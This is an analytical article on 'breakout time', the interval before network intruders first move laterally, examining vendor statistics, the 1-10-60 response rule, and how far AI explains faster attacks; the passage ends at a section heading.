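# Breakout time: how fast intruders spread through a network, and whether automated defence can keep up

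## What is breakout time, and why do defenders measure it?

Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from a first working foothold in a computer network to another system. The American security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018. Security teams use it as a deadline for stopping an intruder, who holds only one machine or account before the move but may hold many afterwards. CrowdStrike (2018) put the average for 2017 at 1 hour 58 minutes. For 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) gave an average of 29 minutes for intrusions by criminals, which raises the question of whether people can still respond in time or software has to act without them.

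### An intrusion from password to theft

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department types her password into a fake login page, and a criminal uses it to sign in to the company's remote desktop service. This is initial access, the moment an intruder first gains a working foothold in a victim's systems. It happens to large companies too. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group told the US Senate that criminals used compromised credentials to enter Change Healthcare, the group's claims and payments business. They got in through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity.

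The clerk's desktop holds little worth stealing, so the intruder looks for other machines within reach and for accounts with more rights. Dmitri Alperovitch, CrowdStrike's co-founder, told the trade magazine eWEEK (2018) that human attackers spend the interval on this kind of reconnaissance. Then the intruder signs in to a file server as an administrator. Moving from the first compromised system or account to others is called lateral movement, and breakout time ends when it begins. From the file server the intruder reaches the customer database, copies the records out, and may encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

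Some of this leaves traces that defenders can see as it happens. Endpoint monitoring software runs on each laptop and server, records what programs do, and raises an alert when the pattern resembles an attack. The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches alerts and responds to intrusions. An analyst there triages the alert, deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. It may be a false positive, an alert triggered by legitimate activity such as an administrator doing maintenance at an odd hour. If the alert is real, the team moves to containment, which means stopping the intruder's spread, for example by isolating the clerk's machine from the network or disabling her account. In automated containment, software does this without a person approving each action.

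The March 2023 attack on Capita, a British outsourcing company that handles pension records for more than 600 organisations, followed the whole sequence. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave the timings in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). On 22 March, an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Within ten minutes there was a high-priority alert and some automated action, but Capita took 58 hours to quarantine the machine, against a target of one hour. The intruder gained administrator rights and moved into other parts of the network, stole nearly a terabyte of data on 29 and 30 March, then deployed ransomware and reset every user's password on 31 March.

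The dates show why the first lateral move matters. Capita's quarantine took effect on 24 or 25 March, about four days before the theft, but it didn't prevent the theft because the intruder no longer depended on that machine. Before a breakout, the defender only has to rebuild one laptop and change one password. Afterwards, the defender must find out how far the intruder has gone, which accounts the intruder can use, and whether the intruder has left a way back in. Missing any of these can undo the rest of the cleanup. CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term "Zero Trust Security"* (2021) describes this as the difference between "minor cleanup work" and drawn-out forensics.

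When ransomware struck Change Healthcare on 21 February 2024, nine days after the break-in, the company did not know where the intruders had entered, so it cut all connections to its data centres. Pharmacies and doctors across the United States lost the service that handled their claims and payments. According to Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, the recovery team replaced thousands of laptops and rebuilt the data centre network and core services.

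### Where the measure came from

In the early 2010s security firms mostly published dwell time, the time from the start of an intrusion to its discovery, which often ran to hundreds of days. CrowdStrike complained that dwell time does not break down what the intruder did in that period, and so gives a security team little to act on. The company began timing separate stages of an attack, and in 2018 it chose to publish the time to the first lateral move, or breakout. *Breakout Time*, a trade article by one of its marketing directors (Taschler, 2018), argues that the first machine an intruder compromises "is almost never the one" the intruder needs. If so, nearly every serious intrusion requires a breakout, and a defender who always stops intruders before they make that move will rarely face a serious breach.

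CrowdStrike based its first average on incidents it had observed, and Alperovitch presented the result as fairly good news. He told eWEEK that intruders needed almost two hours on average to move beyond the first machine, even though people talk of cyber-attacks happening at the speed of light.

A year later the company was using breakout time to rank groups of intruders by skill, arguing that anyone with money can buy an exploit but not a competent crew to use it. This argument has some merit, but breakout time also depends on the victim. CrowdStrike acknowledges in *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) that an intruder moves much faster through a badly defended network, but expects such differences to even out over many victims. A single company's breakout time may still be well above or below the published average, depending on how it has arranged its accounts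 and machines.

### The 1-10-60 rule

Along with the measure, CrowdStrike offered three targets, which it later named the 1-10-60 rule: detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten, and remediate it within sixty. Alperovitch expected automated tools to meet the first target and people to do much of the work for the second. The third covered ejecting the intruder and cleaning up. The average breakout time was just under two hours, so an organisation that met all three targets would usually finish well before the intruder spread.

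CrowdStrike says many organisations adopted the rule as a performance indicator. Some rehearse intrusions against it, and some write it into contracts with the outside firms that run their monitoring. Few come close to meeting it. MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address "Breakout Time" CrowdStrike Report Says* cites a survey CrowdStrike published in 2019, in which organisations took an average of 162 hours to detect, triage, investigate and contain an incident. CrowdStrike sells products meant to reduce that time, and the survey relies on self-reported data, but even if the figure were greatly exaggerated, the typical organisation would still take days rather than the hour the rule allows.

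The rule's three numbers hide a step. Response delay, the time from the first detectable sign of an intrusion to effective containment, has four parts:

- Detection runs from the first sign to an alert.
- Triage runs from the alert to a judgement that it is real and urgent.
- Decision runs from that judgement to the choice of an action by someone with the authority to choose.
- Containment runs from the choice until the action has taken effect.

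This follows the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, which CrowdStrike cites to explain why speed matters. The security technologist Bruce Schneier had applied the same steps to incident response some years earlier, in *The Future of Incident Response* (2014). For Schneier, observing means knowing in real time what is happening on the network, and orienting means working out what it signifies for the particular organisation. The 1-10-60 rule sets separate time limits for observing and orienting, but it groups deciding with containment and cleanup under the last limit. Deciding can take a while, for example when a team must choose whether to cut off a payroll server because of one alert.

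Dividing the delay into stages shows where a slow response went wrong. Detection took only minutes of Capita's 58-hour delay, so a faster detector would have saved little time. Triage failed. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO fines Capita 14 million over 2023 data breach*, nobody classified and escalated the alert properly, and the SOC is understood to have had one analyst on each shift. About 29 hours in, according to the news site The Record, a second security product identified malicious software recovering passwords from browsers. The ICO found that properly configured endpoint software should by then have raised the original alert to the top priority.

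### Time-based security

The idea of defence as a race is older than CrowdStrike. Winn Schwartau, an American writer on information warfare, calls it time-based security. His slides for *Analogue Network Security* date the model to 1994, and *Time-based security explained* (1998), a journal paper, formalised it. He recalled in Times Higher Education that he and a colleague had worked it out in Warsaw.

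Schwartau's starting point is the way people rate safes: by how long the steel holds against a torch. Let P be the time for which a protection holds, D the time to detect an attack and R the time to react. A system is secure if

P > D + R.

His example is a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so it gives no protection and P = 0. The alarm detects the blow in one second (D), and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive (R). D + R is therefore 121 seconds, and because P is zero, all of that is exposure time, E. The owner then has to work out how much a thief can carry off in 121 seconds.

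Schwartau also set P to zero for computer networks because, he argued, nobody could measure how long a firewall would hold. He then worked through a response with generous assumptions: ten seconds to detect the problem, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to get to where they could act, and two minutes to fix it. The network would be exposed for 9 minutes 10 seconds. He thought reaction was the neglected part, and advised administrators to get management to agree in advance which actions each type of detection would permit. He had seen companies come almost to a halt during an attack because they had no such policy.

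Breakout time supplies part of the number that Schwartau lacked. It measures, after the fact, how long the rest of the network stayed out of the intruder's reach, and so can stand in for P when the thing to protect is everything beyond the first machine. One adjustment is necessary. The breakout clock starts at initial access, but response delay starts at the first detectable sign, which may come later. An intruder who signs in with a valid password looks at first like an employee. If *s* is the time from initial access to that first sign, *r* the response delay and *b* the breakout time, containment comes before the breakout only when

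*s* + *r* < *b*.

In the best case, the first sign of an intrusion appears at once (*s* = 0), and a SOC that meets the 1-10-60 targets exactly gets its alert at minute 1. CrowdStrike's wording allows two readings of the later targets. If all the targets run from the start, investigation ends at minute 10 and the final target falls at minute 60. If each begins where the last one ended, those times are minutes 11 and 71. The average intruder breaks out at minute 29, so a team can meet the rule in full and still finish 31 or 42 minutes too late. Against the 2017 average of 118 minutes, the same team would have finished with 58 or 47 minutes to spare.

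A team can follow the rule and still stop an intruder from spreading if it contains first and cleans up later. On either reading of the rule, isolating the machine within 18 minutes of finishing the investigation beats a 29-minute breakout and leaves the rest of the hour for repairs. CrowdStrike itself warned in 2019 that an hour could be too slow against the fastest state-sponsored groups.

### Breakout is not yet loss

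Popular accounts tend to stretch the term beyond what CrowdStrike measures, which is the time until an intruder's first lateral move. Infosecurity Magazine described the 29 minutes as the time until intruders leave "having stolen or destroyed data", and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Five Cyber Metrics Every Naval Officer Needs to Know* compares breakout time to the interval between a pirate's grappling hook catching the rail and the pirates taking control of the ship. After one lateral move, the intruder has access to a second system but may still be a long way from the data. Intruders took Capita's data a week after the first download. A defender who fails to stop the breakout can still contain the intruder before theft or encryption.

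In Schwartau's terms, P is longer when defenders are protecting the data rather than the rest of the network. It is hard to tell from public records how much longer. In *When to Invest in Security*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) searched a public database of breaches for such timings. Of the 1,795 incidents of hacking or malicious software they found, only five had a definite time from compromise to theft, ranging from two days to two months. These cases are old and far too few for an average.

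Containing an intruder late costs a company more than doing so early, but usually much less than not doing so at all. An article for RSA Conference, a security industry event, uses the theft of payment card numbers and other sensitive data from the American retailer Target as an example. If Target had stopped the intruder before the download, it would still have had to check and reinstall its systems, but the article estimates that the company would have avoided more than $150 million in legal settlements, damage to the brand and similar costs. The figure is a rough one for a hypothetical case, but it is hard to dispute that Target would have lost less. Containment can help even after encryption has begun. Witty told the Senate that cutting off Change Healthcare had kept the attack from spreading to the rest of UnitedHealth Group.

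The defender therefore needs a usable detection, one early enough for containment to take effect before the intruder reaches the goal. Breakout is a convenient earlier deadline, and in most intrusions it leaves a safety margin. It leaves none where the first account already opens the valuable data, as a login to a cloud service may, because the intruder can then steal the data without moving laterally. Intruders also don't always take days to get from breakout to their goal. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike (2026) reported, the intruder began taking data out within four minutes of initial access, when a SOC following the 1-10-60 rule could still have been investigating the alert.

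## How fast do intruders move, according to the published figures?

CrowdStrike's 29-minute average measures the time until an intruder's first lateral move. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026), from another American security-software company, uses the same endpoint, but most of the other figures that security companies publish measure something else. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, gives the time until a second criminal group receives access gained by a first. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives the time until data is stolen, in cases handled by the company's own responders. The British company Sophos (2026) measures the time until the intruder reaches the server that controls a network's accounts.

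| Publisher | What stops the clock | Cases | Statistic | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First lateral move | Intrusions by criminals | Average | 48 min (2024) | 29 min (2025) |
| CrowdStrike | First lateral move | One intrusion | Fastest | | 27 s (2025) |
| ReliaQuest | First lateral move | Customers' incidents | Average | 48 min (2024) | 34 min (2025) |
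| ReliaQuest | First lateral move | One intrusion | Fastest | 27 min (2024) | 4 min (2025) |
| ReliaQuest | Theft of data | One intrusion | Fastest | 4 h 29 min (2024) | 6 min (2025) |
| Mandiant | A second group has access | Intrusions passed from one group to another | Median | Over 8 h (2022) | 22 s (2025) |
| Mandiant | Discovery | All its investigations | Median | 11 days (2024) | 14 days (2025) |
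| Palo Alto Networks | Theft of data | Over 750 major incidents | Fastest quarter | 285 min (a year before) | 72 min (Oct 2024 to Sept 2025) |
| Sophos | Arrival at the account server | Over 600 incidents | Median | 11 h (2025 report) | 3.4 h (2026 report) |

The choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of event. Suppose five intruders break out after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 95 minutes. The one slow intruder raises the average to 29 minutes, but the median, the middle value, is 15. A team that needs 25 minutes to contain an intrusion is faster than the average breakout time but would still be too late for four of the five intruders.

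CrowdStrike (2022) reported an average breakout time of 84 minutes for criminals between July 2021 and June 2022, with about 30% of them moving in under half an hour. The other 70% must therefore have averaged between 107 and 120 minutes. A team that always took an hour to respond would have beaten the average, but at least three in ten intruders would have moved on before it finished.

### CrowdStrike's average, year by year

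CrowdStrike's average more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2019 before it began to fall.

| Year | Average breakout time | Whose intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 h 58 min | All observed |
| 2018 | 4 h 37 min | All observed |
| 2019 | 9 h | All observed |
| 2020 | 4 h 28 min | Attackers in general |
| 2021 | 1 h 38 min | Criminals |
| 2022 | 1 h 24 min | Criminals |
| 2023 | 1 h 2 min | Criminals |
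| 2024 | 48 min | Criminals |
| 2025 | 29 min | Criminals |

CrowdStrike attributed the 2018 rise in average breakout time to more slow-moving intruders and better security, according to FedTech (2019), a magazine on government technology. Only the second reason is to defenders' credit. CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) attributes the next rise to a surge in attacks by criminals, who at that time took much longer to break out than state-backed groups. The state-backed groups' pace had hardly changed. The overall average can therefore rise without anyone slowing down, if the slower group makes up more of the cases.

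CrowdStrike's *Annual Threat Report Details Attacker Insights and Reveals Industry's First Adversary Rankings* (2019) shows large differences in average breakout time between groups in 2018. Russian state groups averaged 18 minutes 49 seconds, North Korean groups 2 hours 20 minutes, Chinese groups 4 hours and Iranian groups 5 hours 9 minutes. Criminals were slowest, averaging 9 hours 42 minutes, although some could match the fastest state groups. These averages include only intrusions in which CrowdStrike detected lateral movement and could tell who was responsible.

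Breakouts in under half an hour therefore date back to at least 2018, when Russian intelligence intruders were already faster, on average, than criminals were in 2025. Ordinary criminals, who attack far more kinds of organisation, now move at a similar pace. By CrowdStrike's figures, their average breakout time fell to a twentieth of its 2018 level in seven years, though changes in which cases the company could time may account for part of the fall.

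The figures since 2021 are the easiest to compare because they all cover criminals, and they fall every year. Infosecurity Magazine lists the values after 2021 as 84, 62, 48 and 29 minutes. These figures still leave out some intrusions. IT World Canada's *Hackers move from initial compromise to a second host in 90 minutes* (2022) notes that the 2021 average covers only attacks for which CrowdStrike could derive a breakout time. Comparing 29 minutes with the original 118 minutes from 2017 is less reliable, because the 2017 figure covers both criminals and states.

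Sources disagree about the average breakout time in 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker "Breakout" Time Halves in 2020* (2021) gives 4 hours 28 minutes, but TechTarget (2022) gives 92 minutes, which would make the 2021 average of 98 minutes a slight rise. The 92-minute figure appears in CrowdStrike's *Adversaries are Accelerating Targeted Access to Critical Networks* (2021), the September announcement of a separate report by the company's threat hunters. The announcement calls it a threefold decrease from 2020, which fits a 2020 average of about four and a half hours. The next edition of the threat hunters' report covered July to June, so the 92 minutes is probably the average for the year to mid-2021. If so, the average fell by almost two-thirds between the calendar years 2020 and 2021.

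### ReliaQuest's averages and records

The average breakout time among ReliaQuest's customers was also 48 minutes in 2024, according to its *Speed of cyber-attacks increased in 2024*, and fell to 34 minutes in 2025. The two companies have different customers, but their averages matched in the first year and were five minutes apart in the second. Both sell products for responding faster, so neither is disinterested, but the agreement makes it less likely that the half-hour figure is a quirk of one company's data.

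CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest agree much less on the fastest cases. CrowdStrike's fastest recorded breakout took 27 seconds, less than half the minute that the 1-10-60 rule allows for detection. ReliaQuest's took 4 minutes, down from 27 minutes in 2024. The 2024 record looks slow, because CrowdStrike found that roughly three in ten criminals were already breaking out within half an hour in 2021 and 2022. A record depends on a single intrusion, and a company that watches more intrusions is more likely to see an exceptionally fast one.

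ReliaQuest also timed the theft of data. The fastest case took 4 hours 29 minutes in 2024 and 6 minutes in 2025. The 6-minute theft and the 4-minute breakout may come from different intrusions, so the two-minute difference may not be the time an intruder needed to find and remove the data. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, by ReliaQuest researchers Feminella and Keyes (2026), attributes much of the speed to the accounts that intruders start with. In 47% of incidents, the intruder had extensive rights from the outset and did not have to acquire them.

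### Mandiant's 22 seconds

Some criminal groups specialise in using malicious advertisements or fake browser updates to infect many organisations, and leave the ransomware or extortion to others. Mandiant measures the hand-off time, from when one such group gains access to when a second group has it. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The old interval included the time needed to sell access. A group that advertises its access on a criminal forum has to wait for a buyer, who then has to connect. Mandiant found that by 2025 the first group was increasingly working with a particular partner and installing that partner's malware, or a hidden connection for the partner to use, during the initial infection. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) adds that an automated process often accounts for the short interval. Then 22 seconds is roughly the time one program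 needs to deliver another.

After a 22-second hand-off, the second criminal might return to the prepared machine within the hour or the following week, and until then the intruder may have reached nothing beyond it. Hand-off time is therefore a poor guide to how soon a breakout follows. Faster hand-offs do, however, leave defenders less time to respond. In 2022, a team that found a minor infection after three hours would often have removed it before any ransomware group could use it, but in 2025 that group would usually have had its own way in from the start. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, concludes that a SOC should treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

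The figure also applies only to cases where one group passes access to another. Mandiant found that an earlier compromise was the way in for 10% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. In ransomware cases the share was 30%, twice the 2024 level, so the short hand-off matters most for ransomware, which does the most visible damage.

### Why dwell time rose at the same time

Mandiant also reported that median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The median had fallen from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek, so the recent rise is small compared with the earlier decline. It still seems to contradict the sharp fall in hand-off time.

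Hand-off time ends with an action by the intruders, while dwell time ends when somebody discovers them, so intruders can move quickly and still go undetected for a long time. A single intrusion can include a hand-off after 22 seconds, a breakout half an hour later and discovery after 14 days.

Much of the rise comes from a change in the mix of cases. Mandiant handled many intrusions by spies and by North Korean IT workers who had taken jobs under false identities. Both want to stay unnoticed, and the median dwell time for each was 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8%, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

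A change in the mix of cases can raise the median dwell time. Suppose an investigator handles nine intrusions with dwell times of 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 14, 30, 60 and 122 days. The median is the fifth value, 11. The next year, another 122-day espionage case replaces the 7-day case. The median rises to 14, although none of the other eight intrusions lasted any longer. It would still be 14 if the criminals among them had made their hand-offs a thousand times faster.

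Ransomware crews also tend to end the dwell time themselves, because they have to reveal the intrusion to get paid. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. If a crew encrypts everything on the second day, the dwell time is therefore recorded as two days, which can be mistaken for good detection even though the victim didn't detect the intrusion.

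Sophos reports a much shorter median of three days, which it attributes to both defenders and attackers. Some of its cases come from customers whose systems it monitors around the clock, where intrusions tend to be discovered quickly. Sophos describes three days as a decline, but SecurityBrief UK had reported a median of two days from the previous year's edition, down from four after Sophos added the monitored customers to its data. Both statements can be true only if the newer comparison uses a different set of cases, so the Sophos series is a poor guide to whether the median is rising or falling.

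### Clocks that run to theft or control

Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) reports that the time from initial access to the removal of data had dropped to 72 minutes "in the fastest attacks". KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that these were the fastest 25% of intrusions, and that the previous year's figure was 285 minutes. This could mean that a quarter of intruders had taken data within 72 minutes, or that the fastest quarter took 72 minutes on average. Either way, the figure doesn't measure the speed of a typical intrusion. Palo Alto Networks' *The Briefing Behind the 2026 Global IR Report* (2026) mentions thefts that took less than an hour.

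Sophos measures how long intruders take to reach the server that runs Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which most large organisations keep their accounts and permissions. An intruder who takes over that server can usually sign in anywhere on the network. Intruders reached it in 3.4 hours, which Tech Economy (2026) identifies as a median. Few other published figures are medians. The median in the previous report was 11 hours, but SecurityBrief UK says that time was measured from the attacker's "initial movement", which may differ from initial access.

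The Sophos figure is understandably several times longer than a breakout, since the first lateral move may take an intruder only to a neighbouring desktop, several moves from the directory server. But the companies' figures can't be treated as stages of one attack. Put on one timeline, they would have the intruder break out at minute 29, remove the data at minute 72 and reach the directory server at minute 204, about two hours after the theft. An individual attack could happen in that order, but here the order results from combining Palo Alto Networks' fastest quarter with Sophos's median.

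Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly described the 29 minutes as the time until intruders leave with the data. That would mean CrowdStrike's average criminal finishes in less than half the time that Palo Alto Networks gives for its fastest quarter. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Cybercriminals take bold steps forward as confidence soars* (2021) made the opposite mistake, presenting the 2020 average of 4 hours 28 minutes as the time an attacker needs to gain access to an entry point, when breakout time is measured from that access onward.

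Other published figures cover the period before entry. Kutscher gives a mean time to exploit of about minus seven days for 2025, which means that attackers were using flaws, on average, about a week before the software maker released a fix. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. These figures are relevant to how quickly an organisation must fix its software, but a defender cannot add them to or subtract them from a breakout time.

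### Less time or more speed

CrowdStrike describes the change in breakout time from 48 to 29 minutes as a 65% increase in speed. The time fell by 40%; a 65% cut would have brought it down to 17 minutes.

Both percentages are correct. If a task took *a* minutes before and takes *b* minutes now, then

reduction in time = 1 − *b*/*a*

increase in speed = *a*/*b* − 1

With *a* = 48 and *b* = 29, the first formula gives 0.40 and the second gives about 0.65. The second always gives the larger number when a task gets faster, because a reduction in time cannot exceed 100% but an increase in speed has no upper limit.

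Feminella and Keyes describe the fall in ReliaQuest's fastest breakout time, from 27 minutes to 4, as "an 85% acceleration", but 85% is the reduction in time. CrowdStrike's formula gives the increase in speed, which here would be 575%. Applying both formulas to each company's figures makes them comparable.

| Figure | Change | Reduction in time | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, average breakout | 48 to 29 min | 40% | 65% |
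| ReliaQuest, average breakout | 48 to 34 min | 29% | 41% |
| ReliaQuest, fastest breakout | 27 to 4 min | 85% | 575% |
| ReliaQuest, fastest theft | 269 to 6 min | 98% | About 4,400% |
| Palo Alto Networks, theft in the fastest quarter | 285 to 72 min | 75% | 296% |
| Sophos, arrival at the directory server | 11 to 3.4 h | 69% | 224% |

Average breakout time fell by 40% in CrowdStrike's figures and by 29% in ReliaQuest's. CrowdStrike's headline figure is 65% because it measures the increase in speed rather than the reduction in time, which makes its change look more than twice as large as ReliaQuest's. Palo Alto Networks' "4x increase in speed" is also overstated. Intruders who take 72 minutes instead of 285 are about four times as fast, which is an increase of about three times the original speed.

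By CrowdStrike's averages, a SOC had 19 minutes less to contain a criminal intruder in 2025 than in 2024. A team that needed 40 minutes from initial access to containment would have beaten the 2024 average of 48 minutes but missed the 2025 average of 29.

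## Do the figures show that intruders are getting faster, and is AI the cause?

Intruders are probably getting faster, since companies that time different events in different sets of victims all report shorter intervals. How much faster is less certain, because an average breakout time can fall when defenders improve, even if no intruder gets faster. The evidence that AI is responsible is weaker. CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest both attribute some of the speed to AI, but neither has supported this with separate breakout times for intrusions with and without AI.

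### How an average can fall when nobody speeds up

Suppose five intruders break out after 2, 5, 10, 20 and 108 minutes. Their mean breakout time is 29 minutes, and the median is 10.

Now suppose defenders improve, and remove every intruder who is still on the first machine after 30 minutes. The slowest intruder never makes a lateral move, so that intrusion has no breakout time and drops out of the data. The mean of the other four is

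(2 + 5 + 10 + 20) / 4 = 9.25 minutes.

The average has fallen by 68% because the defenders stopped one more intruder, although all five worked at the same pace as before. Concluding that intruders had tripled their speed would be survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that got through a filter.

Using the median doesn't fix this problem, because the median of the four remaining times is 7.5 minutes. The solution is to keep the fifth intrusion in the data as "more than 30 minutes", which leaves the median of all five at 10 minutes. CrowdStrike's published rule for 2018 counted only intrusions in which the company saw lateral movement, so it would leave out the fifth.

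Survivorship bias can explain a large fall in average breakout time only if defenders often stop intruders within the first hour, and most don't. John Dilgen, a researcher at ReliaQuest, found in 2025 that security teams relying on manual methods took eight hours on average to contain an attack. The bias should be strongest among organisations whose software isolates machines automatically. CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest both sell such software, so a growing number of their customers may use it. The bias could well explain part of the fall in the two companies' averages, but probably not all of it.

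### What the companies disclose

In its summary of the 2026 report, CrowdStrike does not say how many intrusions it timed, give a median or explain how it dates initial access. The company says it tracks more than 280 named groups, but that does not show how many intrusions it timed, since one group may account for hundreds and another for none.

ReliaQuest discloses a little more. Feminella and Keyes say the 2026 report draws on thousands of incidents, and Bromley, Evans and Keyes (2025) say the previous year's report used only confirmed customer incidents. Neither team says how many of those incidents included a lateral move, and only those can count towards an average breakout time. The 750 cases from Palo Alto Networks come from more than 50 countries, but they are all major incidents, so they are unlikely to include intrusions that victims stopped early.

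ReliaQuest's figures suggest that these averages can be unstable. Dilgen reported an average breakout time of 18 minutes for June to August 2025, about half the 34 minutes the company later gave for the whole year. If timed intrusions were spread evenly over the year, the other nine months must have averaged about 39 minutes. Either intruders were exceptionally fast that summer, or a few months of data are not enough to show a trend.

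Breakout times can also be wrong because investigators misjudge when the intrusion began. Suppose an intruder signs in at 9:00 through a remote-access service that keeps no logs, first appears in the records at 9:40, and moves to a second machine at 9:50. The true breakout time is 50 minutes, but an investigator who relies on the records will put it at 10. ReliaQuest's *Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) lists insufficient logging among the main weaknesses behind incidents at the company's customers. The error may be growing. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025, and an intruder who signs in with a valid password leaves a less obvious first trace than one who installs a malicious program.

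Intruders who arrive with extensive rights have also done some of their work before breakout time begins. If an intruder spends a week tricking a help desk into resetting an administrator's password, then breaks out four minutes after signing in, the breakout time is four minutes. The defender has less time to respond after the sign-in, but the attack as a whole may be no quicker than before.

### What agreement between sellers adds

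All these companies earn money from customers who worry about speed. ReliaQuest's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026) declares that "The Only Way to Fight AI Is With AI" and credits ReliaQuest's own product with an average containment time of four minutes, the same as the fastest breakout the company recorded. A commercial interest doesn't make the figures false, but it does affect which ones reach the headline, and a company will usually choose a record over a median.

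CrowdStrike's and ReliaQuest's figures agree, but they could share the same faults. Both companies watch organisations that can afford monitoring, and both may miss intruders whom their customers stop early.

Agreement between different measures is more persuasive. Sophos's median time to reach the directory server fell, and so did the time to theft in Palo Alto Networks' fastest quarter of cases. *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, describes attackers as carrying out familiar methods faster rather than inventing new ones. Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity Europe 2026* (2026) reports that Stuart McKenzie of Mandiant told a London conference that attackers had become faster, though he added that some still prefer to stay hidden for a long time. These sources are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction. The size of the change remains unsettled,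 and a series from a government agency with published case numbers would do more to establish it than another vendor's average.

### What a 27-second record can show

The fastest recorded intruder moved to a second system 27 seconds after getting in, so a defence that depends on a person reading an alert will sometimes be too slow. Survivorship bias doesn't affect this record, because removing the slowest intruders from the data doesn't change the fastest time.

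Records are a poor guide to the trend, however, because the size of the sample affects them so strongly. If each intrusion has a chance *p* of a breakout in under 30 seconds, the chance of seeing at least one among *n* intrusions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a thousand, a company that times 500 intrusions has a 39% chance of recording such a case, and one that times 2,000 has an 86% chance, even though the intruders are no faster. CrowdStrike's record was about 7 minutes in its 2023 threat-hunting data, according to the training organisation SANS. It was 51 seconds a year before the 27-second case, according to remarks by Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of counter adversary operations, reported in Slashdot's *CrowdStrike Says Attackers Are Moving Through Networks in Under 30 Minutes* (2026). The fall is so steep that a growing sample probably doesn't explain all of it, but nobody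 outside the company can work out how much it explains without knowing how many intrusions CrowdStrike timed.

A columnist for the trade publication SC Media also says the 27 seconds measure only how long the attack took to run. The intruder had already built the tools for collecting passwords and moving between machines, and may have needed only a way in. On this reading, the record reflects good preparation, and no one had to make a complex decision in that time.

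### The evidence that AI is responsible

CrowdStrike announced in February 2026 that "AI-enabled adversaries" had increased their operations by 89% in a year, and that average breakout time had fallen to 29 minutes "as AI accelerated attacks". Readers could easily infer that AI caused the fall, and TechRadar's *‘This is an AI arms race’* (2026) stated that intruders had reached this speed by using generative AI.

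The 89% figure counts attacks by groups that use AI. A group that uses a chatbot to write its phishing emails and does everything else by hand could qualify, and all its attacks would then count. The figure also measures the number of attacks, and a group can attack more victims without moving faster through any one network.

CrowdStrike gives three examples of groups using AI, but only one is relevant to the 29-minute average. The average covers criminals, so it shouldn't include Fancy Bear, a Russian state group whose malware used a language model to automate reconnaissance and document collection, or Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that used AI to create false identities. The third example is Punk Spider, a criminal group that used AI-generated scripts to extract passwords more quickly, which could plausibly shorten a breakout. CrowdStrike doesn't say how long Punk Spider's breakouts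 took, or whether groups without AI were slower.

ReliaQuest reports that 80% of the ransomware groups it analysed used AI or automation. The figure is based on what the groups advertised. Dilgen studied posts on a Russian-language forum in which groups that rent out ransomware recruit other criminals, and counted those that offered "automation or AI". Most of the features he lists are ordinary automation, such as choosing an encryption method according to file size or finding other machines on a network. He doesn't state how many groups he analysed, and his three main percentages, 80, 60 and 50, would all fit a sample of ten.

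The AI in Dilgen's examples has little to do with breakout. Two groups, Chaos and Nova, offer chatbots for negotiating ransoms, a step that comes after the intruder has spread. They were among the least successful groups he describes, with Chaos naming about two victims a month and Nova about six. Qilin, the market leader, named almost 60 a month, and none of the features he lists for it requires a language model. Dilgen believes automation is almost certainly making ransomware attacks faster, and he may be right, but he doesn't compare breakout times between groups that offer automation and groups that don't.

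Later reports have exaggerated what the 80% figure measures. Dilgen counted groups that offered automation or AI, but ReliaQuest's 2026 announcement said these groups used it in their attacks. Information Security Buzz then reported the figure as 80% of all ransomware attacks, and Cybersecurity Dive left out ordinary automation, reporting that the vast majority of groups use "AI-powered tools".

### Passwords, prepared tools and scripts

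The same companies offer other explanations for the speed, often with better evidence. One is that intruders had extensive rights from the start in nearly half of ReliaQuest's incidents. ReliaQuest acknowledges in its annual report that "AI wasn't the only accelerant", and points to phone calls that trick help desks and to intruders' use of software already on the victim's machines. In its announcement, it attributes the fastest thefts to scripts and legitimate tools.

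CrowdStrike reported in August 2026 that criminals it calls Snarky Spider, who trick employees over the phone, went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The account already had access to the data, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention AI in describing the case.

AI may still have helped to write the script or prepare the caller. Its contribution is hard to measure because a script looks much the same in a victim's records whether a person or a language model wrote it. To separate AI's effect from that of stolen passwords, an investigator would have to compare intrusions that began with similar access rights, some with known AI use and some without.

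### Hutchins's argument

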